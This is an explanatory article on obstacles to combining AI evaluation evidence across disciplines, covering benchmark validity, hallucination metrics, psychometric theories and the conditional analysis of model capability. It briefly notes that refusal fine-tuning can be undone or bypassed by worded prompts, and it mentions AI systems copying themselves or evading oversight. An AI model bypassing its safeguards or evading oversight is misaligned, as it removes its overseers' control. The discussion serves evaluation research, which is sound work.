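# Obstacles to combining evidence from different disciplines in AI evaluation

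## Why is evidence about AI systems hard to combine across disciplines?

AI evaluation measures how AI systems behave and how they affect people and societies, to inform decisions about their use. Its oldest method, giving competing programs the same test and comparing their scores, dates from the 1980s and comes from computer science. As general-purpose chatbots spread, psychologists, economists, other social scientists and safety engineers began evaluating AI systems with the methods of their own fields. Researchers in all these fields now publish findings about the same systems, often using the same terms. Anyone combining the findings must first establish that they concern the same thing, which is often not the case.

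### One question, three kinds of evidence

To find out whether a chatbot is safe to give medical advice, a computer scientist would most likely test the model on its own. For example, HealthBench, a test from the AI company OpenAI, consists of 5,000 health conversations, with rubrics that physicians wrote for grading the model's replies. The unit of study is the model, and the purpose is usually to compare it with other models or with its predecessor.

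A psychologist would want to study people using the chatbot, because patients leave out symptoms, misread replies, and trust a confident tone more than they should. The psychologist might give volunteers a description of an illness, let some of them consult the chatbot, and record who decides to see a doctor. The unit of analysis is now the person, and the purpose is to understand what people do with the advice.

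For policy researchers, the unit of analysis is a population. They ask how late diagnoses and emergency admissions change when a whole country starts asking chatbots about chest pain, and what to compare the results with. A chatbot that makes mistakes may still be an improvement for people whose alternative was a web search or nothing. The purpose is to decide whether to allow the product, restrict it or pay for it.

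Three researchers could study the same medical chatbot without error and reach different conclusions that don't contradict each other. Physicians may rate its replies highly, even though volunteers who use it make no better decisions than volunteers who don't. A chatbot that helps the average volunteer may still cause harm nationally if it leads the sickest patients to put off seeing a doctor.

Terms from psychology and statistics help distinguish them. Safety in medical advice is a *construct*, an attribute that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from things they can. *Operationalization* is the step from a defined concept to a concrete procedure for measuring it, such as the physicians' rubrics. HealthBench is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it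 is said to measure, and *external validity* is the degree to which a finding holds outside the setting in which researchers obtained it. A finding can hold across settings even if the measure misses its construct. For example, a test made of medical exam questions might rank models identically in every hospital and still measure recall of textbooks rather than safety. The psychologist's experiment, if chance decides who gets the chatbot, is a *randomized controlled trial*, a study that assigns people or groups to conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute average differences in outcome to the condition. One weakness of the experiment is that volunteers acting out an illness may not behave like frightened people who have one.

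Fields differ in how much they worry about inferring a capability or trait from a test score. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capabilities themselves. Psychologists have long had to justify the inference because their questionnaires are noisy and their subject matter is abstract.

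Disciplines also differ over what counts as evidence. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AI personas, language models that stand in for human participants in a study. A developer could test a medical chatbot in a million conversations with simulated patients overnight. Researchers in a field that values scale and efficiency would consider this an advance, but those in a field that values participation and representation would object that no patient had taken part. A more realistic simulation would not settle the dispute, because the two groups disagree about the purpose of the study.

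### Six paradigms of AI evaluation

The division into three groups is a simplification. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) annotated more than 125 papers by their goals, methods and research cultures, meaning who does the work, from which discipline and with what motive. They sorted the papers into six paradigms, each a family of studies with similar aims, methods and background assumptions. A few papers belong to more than one paradigm.

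| Paradigm | Goal | Usual method | Research culture | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Compare systems, track progress | Average score on fixed tasks with an answer key | Researchers, no typical discipline | 72 (57%) |
| Evals | Gain assurance about safety, or understand failures | Adversarial probing for the worst cases | Researchers and companies; security, biology | 13 (10%) |
| Construct-oriented | Understand the abilities behind the scores | Designed tasks plus a statistical model | Cognitive science, psychology | 15 (12%) |
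| Exploratory | Test a hypothesis about how a system processes information | Purpose-built tasks that isolate one behaviour | AI, psychology, cognitive science | 18 (14%) |
| Real-world impact | Compare people who have AI help with people who do not | Trials with human users | Social sciences | 4 (3%) |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | Guarantee a level of performance | Worst-case tests and formal verification | Control theory | 10 (8%) |

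Benchmarking keeps test conditions constant so that any difference in scores can be attributed to the systems. Its known problems are that public questions leak into training data and that a score applies only to the kind of question in the set. "Evals" in this scheme has a narrower meaning than the everyday abbreviation for evaluations. The typical exercise is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. One fatal reply in 5,000 medical conversations barely changes an average score, but it is the kind of failure a red team looks for. Failing to find one does not show that the model is safe.

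Construct-oriented researchers estimate a *latent trait*, an unobserved quantity that a statistical model infers from a pattern of answers. The estimate can remain valid when the test questions change, whereas a raw score may not. But this approach depends on theories of the human mind that may fit a language model badly. Exploratory studies start from a hunch. A well-known one tested whether models that learn "A is B" also learn "B is A", and found that they do not. Burden and colleagues point out that each such study uses a few bespoke tests of a narrow hypothesis, which makes the results hard to combine into a general account of any system.

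Real-world impact studies use randomized trials, a method from medicine and the social sciences. These studies are slow, so the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) comes from software verification. It can offer guarantees, but only if engineers understand how the system works, and nobody understands large language models well enough for that. Engineers have so far used TEVV mainly on self-driving cars and similar machines.

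Burden and colleagues chose papers for variety, so their 3% figure does not estimate how rare impact studies are in the field. They also left out research on how people react to AI systems or think about them, which is much of what the psychologist in the medical example would contribute. However, a review cited in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) suggests that technical and human-centred evaluation are seldom combined. Of its 84 academic and industry papers, 83% covered technical performance, 30% included human-centred evaluation and 15% did both, so half of the papers with human-centred evaluation had no technical measurements to connect it to.

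These communities also use the same names for different activities. Developers and regulators commission a "capability evaluation" to find out whether a system is too dangerous to release, while a business commissions one to find out whether the system can do a job. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses "evaluation" in one article for measuring what a model can do and in another for finding the risks it poses.

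### Jingle, jangle and "hallucination"

Psychologists call two mistakes that follow from this the jingle and jangle fallacies. The *jingle fallacy* is assuming that two measures capture the same construct because they share a name, which leads researchers to pool results that do not belong together. The *jangle fallacy* is assuming that two measures capture different constructs because their names differ, which can lead them to count one finding twice, as if two independent lines of evidence supported it. Researchers also confuse the two terms. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), for example, uses "jangle" to describe the jingle fallacy, in which results accumulate under one label although the underlying variables differ.

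"Hallucination" is an example of jingle, the use of one word for different things. Olteanu and colleagues report that AI researchers have used it to mean producing nonsense, factual errors, content absent from the input, content absent from the training data, or some mixture of these. If a chatbot summarises a patient's notes and adds, correctly, that penicillin can cause a rash, it has hallucinated in the sense of adding content absent from the input, but it has not made a factual error. If the notes contain a wrong dose and the summary repeats it, the chatbot has hallucinated only in the sense of making a factual error. Each meaning could serve as a *systematized concept*, an explicit definition of what will be measured, chosen from a word's many meanings. Hallucination rates are hard to combine when researchers publish them without choosing a meaning, or without stating which they chose.

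Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently of their makers, does say. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, the "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate leaves out correct answers. It is the share of the remaining questions that a model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper by Jackson, Keating and colleagues that introduced the test, explains this choice. Many evaluations reward a model for guessing when it is unsure, and the firm wanted scores that favour an honest "I don't know".

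A model's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right. This is sensible to measure, but it is easy to misread as the share of all questions the model answers wrongly, which is the rate multiplied by the proportion of questions it did not get right. Suppose two models each face 100 questions, with no partial answers. Model A gets 80 right, gets 12 wrong, and declines 8, so its hallucination rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Model B gets 40 right, gets 18 wrong, and declines 42, so its rate is 18 out of 60, or 30%. Model A has twice the hallucination rate but a third fewer wrong answers.

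Real models have produced the same reversal. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that at the test's launch in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1, at its high setting, had 39% and 81%. Multiplying each model's hallucination rate by the share of questions it didn't answer correctly shows that Gemini answered about 41% of all questions wrongly and GPT-5.1 about 49%. Which model is better depends on the user. A patient who believes every reply should care about the total of wrong answers. The hallucination rate is more useful to a physician who can check doubtful points and mainly needs the model to flag them.

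Different organisations can also use the term "hallucination rate" for different measures. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 51% in September, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's own launch announcement gave rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, and that Astra's figure changed to 2% for a while and then back. Both sets of figures show that the newer model improved, but the two rates for Astra differ by a factor of twelve, and outsiders cannot convert one into the other. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation gave hardly any details of its test and omitted even the number of questions.

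It is then easy to make a careless comparison. On Artificial Analysis' test, the best result at the start of November 2026 was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A reader who compared this with OpenAI's figure of 4.2% for Astra might conclude that the two models perform equally well. On Artificial Analysis' measure, however, Gemini 4 Argon's result is 4% and Astra's is 51%, though Astra's comes from a slightly older set of questions.

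*Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the model capabilities of concern under the EU AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to regulation, 61.6% dealt with the tendency to hallucinate. None of the questions covered capabilities that would matter if a system escaped human control, such as copying itself or evading oversight.

### How common the problem is

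Hallucination might be an unusual case. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems across the field. They ran 53 models through 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each purports to measure, and checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models in the same order. They set aside eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of formatting problems.

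For several safety labels (refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content, bias), benchmarks with the same label often had near-zero or negative agreement. A model that scores well on one test of bias may score poorly on another. By contrast, capability benchmarks labelled "reasoning" agreed with those labelled "knowledge" about as well as benchmarks within each label agreed with one another. Desai and colleagues do not use the terms, but the safety result looks like jingle and the capability result like jangle.

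The evidence for jingle is stronger than the evidence for jangle. Weak agreement between bias tests may mean that bias has several real dimensions rather than that a test is bad, as the researchers stress, but in either case one score cannot stand in for another. Strong agreement between tests of reasoning and knowledge is less conclusive, because a general ability that raises a model's results on every test could produce the observed pattern even if the two are distinct, just as height and weight rise together in children without being the same thing. The analysis did not control for such an ability.

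BBQ, a test of social bias, shows how a benchmark's label can mislead. In one example, a model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that it's impossible to tell. A model that picks John may be prejudiced, or it may reason badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other bias tests. Companies that release commercial models often report BBQ as their only bias benchmark.

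Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. These were all automated tests from computer science. A multiple-choice score differs far more from a clinical interview or a hospital's admission records than these tests differ from one another, so there is little reason to expect results from different disciplines to agree merely because the concept has the same name.

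Evidence about AI systems is hard to combine across disciplines partly because many benchmark designers never clearly define what they are measuring. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used a keyword search, then a language model, then human reviewers to narrow 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences to 445 that each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Then 29 experts coded the articles using the same questions about the phenomenon, tasks, scoring and claims.

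About 22% of the articles did not define what the benchmark was supposed to measure. Of the 78.2% that did, 47.8% used a contested definition, for a phenomenon such as "harmlessness" that has many possible meanings or no clear one. This is about 37% of all the benchmarks, so roughly three in five had either a contested definition or none. (The paper's recommendations give the 47.8% as a share of all benchmarks, which appears to be a slip.) In 61.2% of cases, the benchmark targeted a composite, such as "agentic capabilities", which includes recognising what a user wants and producing output in the right format. Composites are acceptable in themselves, but two tests of the same named composite can combine its parts differently.

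Almost half of the articles (46.6%) offered no evidence of construct validity, even though authors could meet the standard just by suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, the comparison a hospital would want to see.

These are judgements, and the coders sometimes disagreed. On the 46 articles that two people coded, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore approximate, and the share of "contested" definitions is probably among the less reliable ones. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review and those in specialist journals, which probably contain a good deal of medical work.

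It also stops at 2024, and it starts in 2018 for the machine-learning conferences and in 2020 for the others. Later counts cover far fewer papers or benchmarks. *The Proxy Presumption* covers 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that propose automated measures of social concepts in text, such as ideology. One fully checked its measure against an independent instrument, 12 did so partly and four did not. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, examined the nine coding benchmarks in the release reports of three leading models of October 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon). One benchmark had too little documentation to analyse. Of the other eight, two stated what they measure, and the researchers had to infer it from the tasks for the remaining six. Seven of the eight reported a pass rate, the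 share of solutions that met the acceptance criteria. Berndt and colleagues do not conclude that any of these benchmarks is invalid. Eight programming tests are too few to reveal a trend, but they are among the tests by which the leading companies now ask the public to judge their models.

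## What does it mean to say that a model has a capability?

A pass rate describes how a model did on one set of tasks. The company that publishes it usually wants readers to conclude something broader, such as that the model can program. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what "can" means, and researchers use the word in at least four ways. The table applies each meaning to a medical chatbot whose maker says it can spot dangerous drug combinations.

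| Meaning of "capability" | The chatbot can spot dangerous combinations if... | Mostly used in |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | it answers a large share of a fixed set of questions correctly | Computer science |
| Latent trait | its pattern of answers places it high on an estimated scale of ability | Psychology, educational testing |
| Conditional success | it would reliably spot them if it "tried" | Philosophy |
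| Assisted ability | a nurse or patient who uses it can reliably spot them | Social science, policy research |

A chatbot can have a capability in one of these senses but not in another. If its maker has trained it to refer every question about medicines to a pharmacist, its average score is zero, although it might spot nearly every dangerous combination if it answered. If its training data included the test questions, its average score may be perfect even though it would miss any combination it had not seen. And a chatbot that succeeds whenever it gets a full list of medicines may be little help to a patient who forgets to mention half of them.

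### Averages, latent traits and skills

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that every benchmark score presupposes a theory of capability, which its publishers usually leave unstated. For most benchmarks it is *classical test theory*, which dates from the early twentieth century:

observed score = θ + ε

Here θ is the test-taker's true score and ε is random error. The theory assumes that errors average out to zero and do not depend on θ. For example, a student might misread one question and guess another correctly, and over a long test these errors cancel. In practice, evaluators average the marks, which treats every question as equally informative.

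*Item response theory* drops that last assumption. It treats ability as a latent trait that determines the chance of answering each question correctly:

P(correct answer to question i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aᵢθ − bᵢ))

Here θ is ability, bᵢ is the difficulty of question i, and aᵢ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The chance of a correct answer rises steeply with ability when aᵢ is high and is about the same for everyone when aᵢ is near zero. Test designers estimate aᵢ and bᵢ from the answers of earlier test-takers.

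Suppose a test has four questions, all of difficulty 0. The first two have a discrimination of 2 and the last two a discrimination of 0.5. Model A gets only the first two right, and model B only the last two. Both score 50%, so under classical test theory they are equally capable.

Under item response theory, the usual estimate of a model's ability is the value of θ that makes its actual answers most probable, known as the maximum-likelihood estimate. For model A, this is the value that satisfies

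4 × (1 − p) = q

where p = 1 / (1 + e^−2θ) is the chance of getting one of the first two questions right, and q = 1 / (1 + e^−0.5θ) is the chance for one of the last two. The two sides meet, at about 0.61, when θ is about +0.86. By symmetry, model B's ability is about −0.86. A's mistakes cost it little, because even strong models often miss questions that discriminate weakly. B's mistakes are on the questions that strong models nearly always get right.

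The gap comes entirely from the discriminations. If all four questions had the same discrimination, the two models would tie at zero. Four questions are too few to rank real models, since the standard error of each estimate is about 0.93, larger than the estimate itself. With 400 questions in the same proportions and the same pattern of answers, the estimates would stay at ±0.86 and the averages would still be tied, but the standard error would shrink to about 0.09.

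*Cognitive diagnostic models* replace the single scale with a list of skills that a test-taker either has or lacks. The chance of a correct answer to question i is

1 − sᵢ if the test-taker has the required skills, and gᵢ if not.

The "slip" probability sᵢ allows for careless errors, and the "guess" probability gᵢ for luck and shortcuts. Whoever builds the statistical model has to list the skills each question involves and decide whether a correct answer requires all of them or any one of them. Suppose the first two questions in the example require arithmetic and the last two require knowledge of drug names. Then A has probably mastered only arithmetic and B only drug names, which gives no overall ranking, whereas the earlier analyses of the same eight answers gave a tie and a lead for A.

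### What rewording does to the scores

All three theories come from the study of people, and all three treat whatever ability fails to explain as random. Jo and Wilson argue that language models violate this assumption. A model's answers shift systematically with the wording of the question, the settings that control how much its output varies, and the instructions or conversation that come before. In the terms of classical test theory:

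score on question i = θᵢ + s(wording) + r(settings) + g(context) + … + εᵢ

Making a benchmark longer does not by itself cancel the extra terms. Benchmark designers usually write one version of each question, and the same few people write them all, so a model that performs badly on their style of question will do so throughout. Adding more questions in that style would make the estimate more precise but no less biased.

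One remedy is to phrase each question in many ways and average the results. This recovers θ only if the shifts average to zero over all the ways people would naturally ask, and nobody knows that full range. Evaluators have to choose a substitute set of phrasings, and their choice becomes part of what "capability" means.

Jo and Wilson tested how much wording matters by giving seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families eight tasks, such as picking the longer of two words and spotting sarcasm. They compared each model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy over 20 rewordings of each question, some of which also changed the order of the options. On a given task the two figures differed by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction varied. In the rhyming task, for example, one Llama model scored lower on the original wording than on the rewordings, while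 a Qwen and a Gemma model scored higher. On questions about causation, a small Qwen model and a small Gemma model each scored higher than a larger model from the same family on the original questions, but lower on the rewordings.

Jo and Wilson also report that a model's result on a single rewording typically differed from its average for that question by 10 to 50 points. This is weaker evidence because they seem to have given the model each rewording only once. Each result was therefore either right or wrong, and a model that guessed at random would differ by 50 points even if wording had no effect on it. The differences between whole tasks are more convincing because they average over hundreds of questions. However, one sample rewording in the paper changes "beer" to "bear" in a question about which word rhymes with "declare", which makes both options correct. This may be a misprint, but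 if it isn't, faulty questions caused some of the shift on the rhyming task.

The larger models in the study, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, shifted less, by up to about 8 points on a film-recommendation task and somewhat more on graduate-level science questions. Both are much less capable than GPT-6 Astra and its rivals, so these figures are weak evidence of how sensitive current models are. The argument about the assumptions doesn't depend on the size of the effect, though a small enough effect would make it unimportant in practice.

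Jo and Wilson applied different theories to the same answers. Averages and item response theory mostly ranked the AI models alike, but the analyses by skill agreed less well. In the cognitive diagnostic model, poor social reasoning was the only possible explanation for bad film recommendations. A related model, in which some skills depend on others, added world knowledge as a skill, and the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly. A developer deciding what to fix would have drawn different conclusions from the two analyses because of the researchers' own choice of which skills to include. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to document such choices on a standard card.

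### Tests made for people

AI researchers have borrowed psychology's tests as well as its statistics. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's results on university-entrance and professional exams with those of human candidates, and other researchers have given models IQ tests and personality questionnaires. In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) object to treating the results as evidence that models have human traits.

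One argument against using human psychological tests on language models starts with how psychologists build them. They define a trait, write questions that should reflect it, give the questions to a sample from a defined population, and keep those whose answers vary with the trait as the theory predicts. The finished test is calibrated for that population. A language model doesn't belong to that population and may have nothing that corresponds to the trait, so although it will still produce a score, the score may not measure the trait.

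Before comparing two groups on a test, psychologists check for *measurement invariance*, which means that test-takers with the same level of a trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. They often do this by comparing *factor loadings*, which show how strongly the answers to a question vary with a trait. Sühr and colleagues give the example of a question from a standard personality questionnaire, on which people rate whether they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, this question had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers (0.60²). In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation, and the question did not load strongly on any of the other four personality traits.

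One weakness of the comparison is that the human loadings reflect differences between people, while GPT-4's reflect differences between runs of one model, which is closer to questioning one person 100 times. A model with a perfectly stable personality would answer identically every time, leaving no variation to analyze. GPT-4 did answer 18 of the 60 questions identically in every run, and the researchers had to leave those out. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is open to dispute, but add that the questionnaire also failed the check in earlier experiments that created variation in other ways, such as having the model answer as different characters.

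They are more persuasive when they criticize a common shortcut, which is to show that a model's average personality scores resemble the human average. On a scale of 1 to 5, human averages lie near the middle. Personality questionnaires include reversed questions, so agreeing raises a trait's score on some questions and lowers it on others. A model that always answers "agree" will therefore also score near the middle, so a score close to the human average can't count as evidence of a human-like personality.

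In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for humans, then compared the scores with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour. In some cases the correlation was negative, so a company that used such a test to choose the least sexist model might pick one of the most sexist.

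The machine-learning researcher Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks by arguing that they have driven progress because they rank models reliably, whatever they measure. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests from scratch, the models' accuracies changed considerably but their ranking hardly did. Sühr and colleagues accept this argument for models trained on the same data, but deny that it supports comparisons with people or the claim that a benchmark measures intelligence.

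*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) offers a more philosophical reply to Sühr and colleagues, who use a demanding definition of validity. Under their definition, a test is valid only if the trait exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. According to the reply, talk of capabilities can help describe and predict what models do even if no such inner trait exists. It does require a *nomological network*, a set of predictions about how the construct relates to other constructs and to observable behaviour. Sühr and colleagues also recommend these networks, so the two sides disagree more about what a capability is than about what to do. On either view, Jung and colleagues' results count against the sexism questionnaire.

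Other researchers keep the human concepts but redefine them as behaviour. Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, start from three models of how people deal with other cultures, drop the parts about motives and feelings, and keep the parts that can appear in an AI model's text. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) applies a similar approach to 14 cognitive domains with 91 subskills, including metacognition, which in people means thinking about one's own thinking. This approach avoids claims about a model's inner life, but it keeps the human words, which makes it easy to commit the jingle fallacy of assuming that two things are the same because they share a name.

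The case against giving models human tests is strongest for personality, where the score has no use unless the trait exists. It is weaker for an exam in a subject like contract law, because the questions resemble some of a lawyer's work, and a model that answers them correctly can at least answer such questions. Its marks do not show that it would make a competent lawyer, though a human candidate with the same marks might. The tests that Sühr and colleagues want to use instead do not exist yet. To calibrate them, researchers would need a representative sample of models, and nobody has settled what that is. A public leaderboard that Sühr and colleagues cite lists about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals.

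### Competence and performance

Any test of a person or machine records what the test-taker did on one occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished this *performance* from *competence*, the underlying knowledge or ability. A fluent speaker who garbles a sentence when tired still knows the language. Psychologists make the same distinction when a child fails a test because the instructions were confusing.

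In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) say that machine-learning researchers often ignore the difference between what a model can do and how it performs on a test. Yet test conditions can greatly change a model's results. Many models do better when the prompt includes a few solved examples or an instruction to reason step by step. On one set of abstract puzzles, models improved when researchers changed how the software split the text into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The models' parameters, the numbers learned in training, did not change. One natural interpretation is that the models already had the ability and the first test failed to bring it out.

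A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, unless the testers have tried hard to elicit it. This is particularly important for dangerous abilities, because developers often fine-tune a model on human ratings of its replies so that it declines harmful requests. The model then produces far less hate speech on a test, but Harding and Sharadin argue that it can usually still do so. The fine-tuning changes the model only slightly, a little further training can undo it, and suitably worded prompts bypass it.

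*Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) describes a less sinister case, in which models have learned "non-causal" ways of solving a problem but may not use them in ordinary tasks. When explicitly asked for such solutions, three models supplied them in 80 to 87% of trials. There were only 90 of these trials, added after the main study, and they show that the ability exists but not how common it is.

A model can also do well on a test without having the capability the test is meant to measure. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely because it treated sentences with many words in common as implying each other. When researchers wrote examples in which this trick gave the wrong answer, its accuracy fell. GPT-4 did well on a set of cause-and-effect questions that it had largely memorised.

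### The conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin want a definition of capability that allows for a model failing at something it can do, or succeeding at something it can't. They adapt one from the philosophical debate about human abilities, where a common proposal is that being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. Their version for AI, the *conditional analysis of model abilities*, is roughly that having a capability means that the model would reliably succeed if it "tried". Most of their work goes into making each part of this definition precise.

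An evaluator first has to decide what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin choose the mathematical function at its core, which takes in a list of tokens and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Everything around the function belongs to the *background conditions*: the software that splits text into tokens, the rule for picking the next token from the scores, hidden instructions from the developer, content filters, and any tools the model can use. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. As a rule of thumb, they count a feature as part of the model if evaluators hold it fixed in every test. They would treat an elaborate system built from many calls to a language model as a new model.

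The next step is to operationalize the capability by specifying a set of *queries* and a *success condition* for each. If the capability is adding two-digit numbers, the pair 23 and 34 is a query, and the model succeeds if it outputs 57. A prompting strategy turns each query into text the model can process, such as "What is 23 + 34?", and the same query could become many different texts. The prompting strategy is one of the background conditions, like the lighting when someone is asked to tell real antiques from fakes.

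One could say that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under at least some background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most AI researchers have something like this definition in mind, and that it counts coincidental successes as capabilities. For example, if a model is given the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and replies 57, its answer is correct, but it has not added the numbers.

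To exclude such cases, they add the condition about trying. A model has a capability if, in some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across the queries: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at the task, then the output is successful. They use "trying" as a convenient label for being directed at the task, and don't assume that the model has intentions or is an agent. An explanation in terms of a goal is good if it predicts what would happen in other circumstances, which evaluators can test by changing the input.

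Their test has two parts. The output should change when the evaluator changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. If a model is adding, its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when "What is 23 + 34?" is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model that was told to output 57 fails the first part because it outputs 57 whatever the numbers are. A model can also try to add and fail. One that answers 58 to both wordings, and 59 when 23 becomes 24, is evidently attempting the sum and getting it wrong by one.

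An evaluation runs many queries under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test for trying, and counts successes among the rest. If the model succeeds reliably under any one set of conditions, it has the capability. Suppose a cautious chatbot gets 1,000 questions about drug combinations, declines 600, and answers 380 of the other 400 correctly. Its average score is 38%, but if all 400 answers pass the test for trying, its conditional success rate is 95%.

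The analysis also changes what counts as a fair comparison between models. Evaluators often give every model the same prompt, but a prompt that suits one model can handicap another, so Harding and Sharadin would look for the conditions in which each does best. The requirement of trying rules out prompts that contain the answer.

### Objections to the conditional analysis

Discarding outputs can conceal a limitation. In the example above, the chatbot may have declined the 600 hardest questions, in which case 95% describes its ability on only the easier ones. Harding and Sharadin accept that the evidence gets weaker as more outputs are discarded, and they warn against claims about a model that tries only on a narrow range of queries, but they give no threshold. An evaluator who uses their method should at least report how many outputs were discarded and whether the questions that produced them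 differed from the rest.

A related problem arises when a model's answer depends on the wording of the question. Suppose a model adds correctly when the question contains a plus sign and goes wrong when it contains the word "sum". The change in wording is irrelevant to the task, so the model's output fails the test for whether it is trying. The evaluator discards the output, and the conditional success rate stays the same. In Jo and Wilson's approach, the errors on the second wording would reduce the average over wordings and lower the model's estimated ability. The conditional rate is useful to a safety team worried about what a skilled attacker could get out of a model under the best conditions, while the average is useful to a hospital that needs to know how the model does with the questions patients type.

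The test for trying barely works for some tasks. In translation, for example, almost any change to the sentence is relevant, so there are few irrelevant changes to try. A test of behaviour also cannot distinguish two abilities that always produce the same outputs, such as understanding a language and imitating understanding perfectly. Harding and Sharadin concede both points and suggest that researchers may have to look for evidence inside the model.

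A deeper difficulty, known to philosophers since the 1960s, is that a person may be unable even to try something they would succeed at if they tried. Suppose fine-tuning worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say the model had lost the ability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin can borrow an amendment from the philosophy of human ability, which requires that there be some action practically available to the agent that would lead to success if the agent tried it. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that amounts to it. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that the amendment does not solve the original problem for people. The hate speech case is hypothetical for now, since no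 known fine-tuning is that thorough. If it arose, the evaluator would have no attempts to count, and the method would give no answer.

A practical objection to the conditional analysis is that it makes negative findings hard to prove. Evaluators can show that a model has a capability by finding one set of conditions in which it succeeds, but to show that it lacks one they would have to rule out every set, and they can only try some. A statement that a model "cannot" help someone make a pathogen therefore means that particular people failed to get it to do so with particular methods in the time they had. This difficulty comes from the nature of abilities more than from the conditional analysis, and an average score tends to hide it.

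### High-impact capabilities in EU law

Lawmakers have to define capabilities while this debate continues. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities" counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties, such as testing it for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. Article 3(64) defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those found in the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

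These provisions have applied since August 2025. According to the law firm Cobalt, amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed some deadlines and added requirements, but did not roll back rules already in force. The Commission can change the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

The definition is relative, so it sets no fixed level of danger. The most advanced models would qualify even if all of them were harmless. A dangerous model could stop matching the definition once its competitors improved, although the compute presumption might still cover it. Applying the definition also requires deciding which models are most advanced, and the answer can depend on the theory of capability. Models A and B in the four-question example have the same average score, but A is well ahead under item response theory.

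The compute threshold avoids these difficulties because it measures an input to the model rather than its ability. Developers can estimate training compute before anyone has tested the model, and wording has no effect on it. But a developer with better algorithms can reach the same level of ability with less compute, which is one reason the Act lets the Commission revise the threshold.

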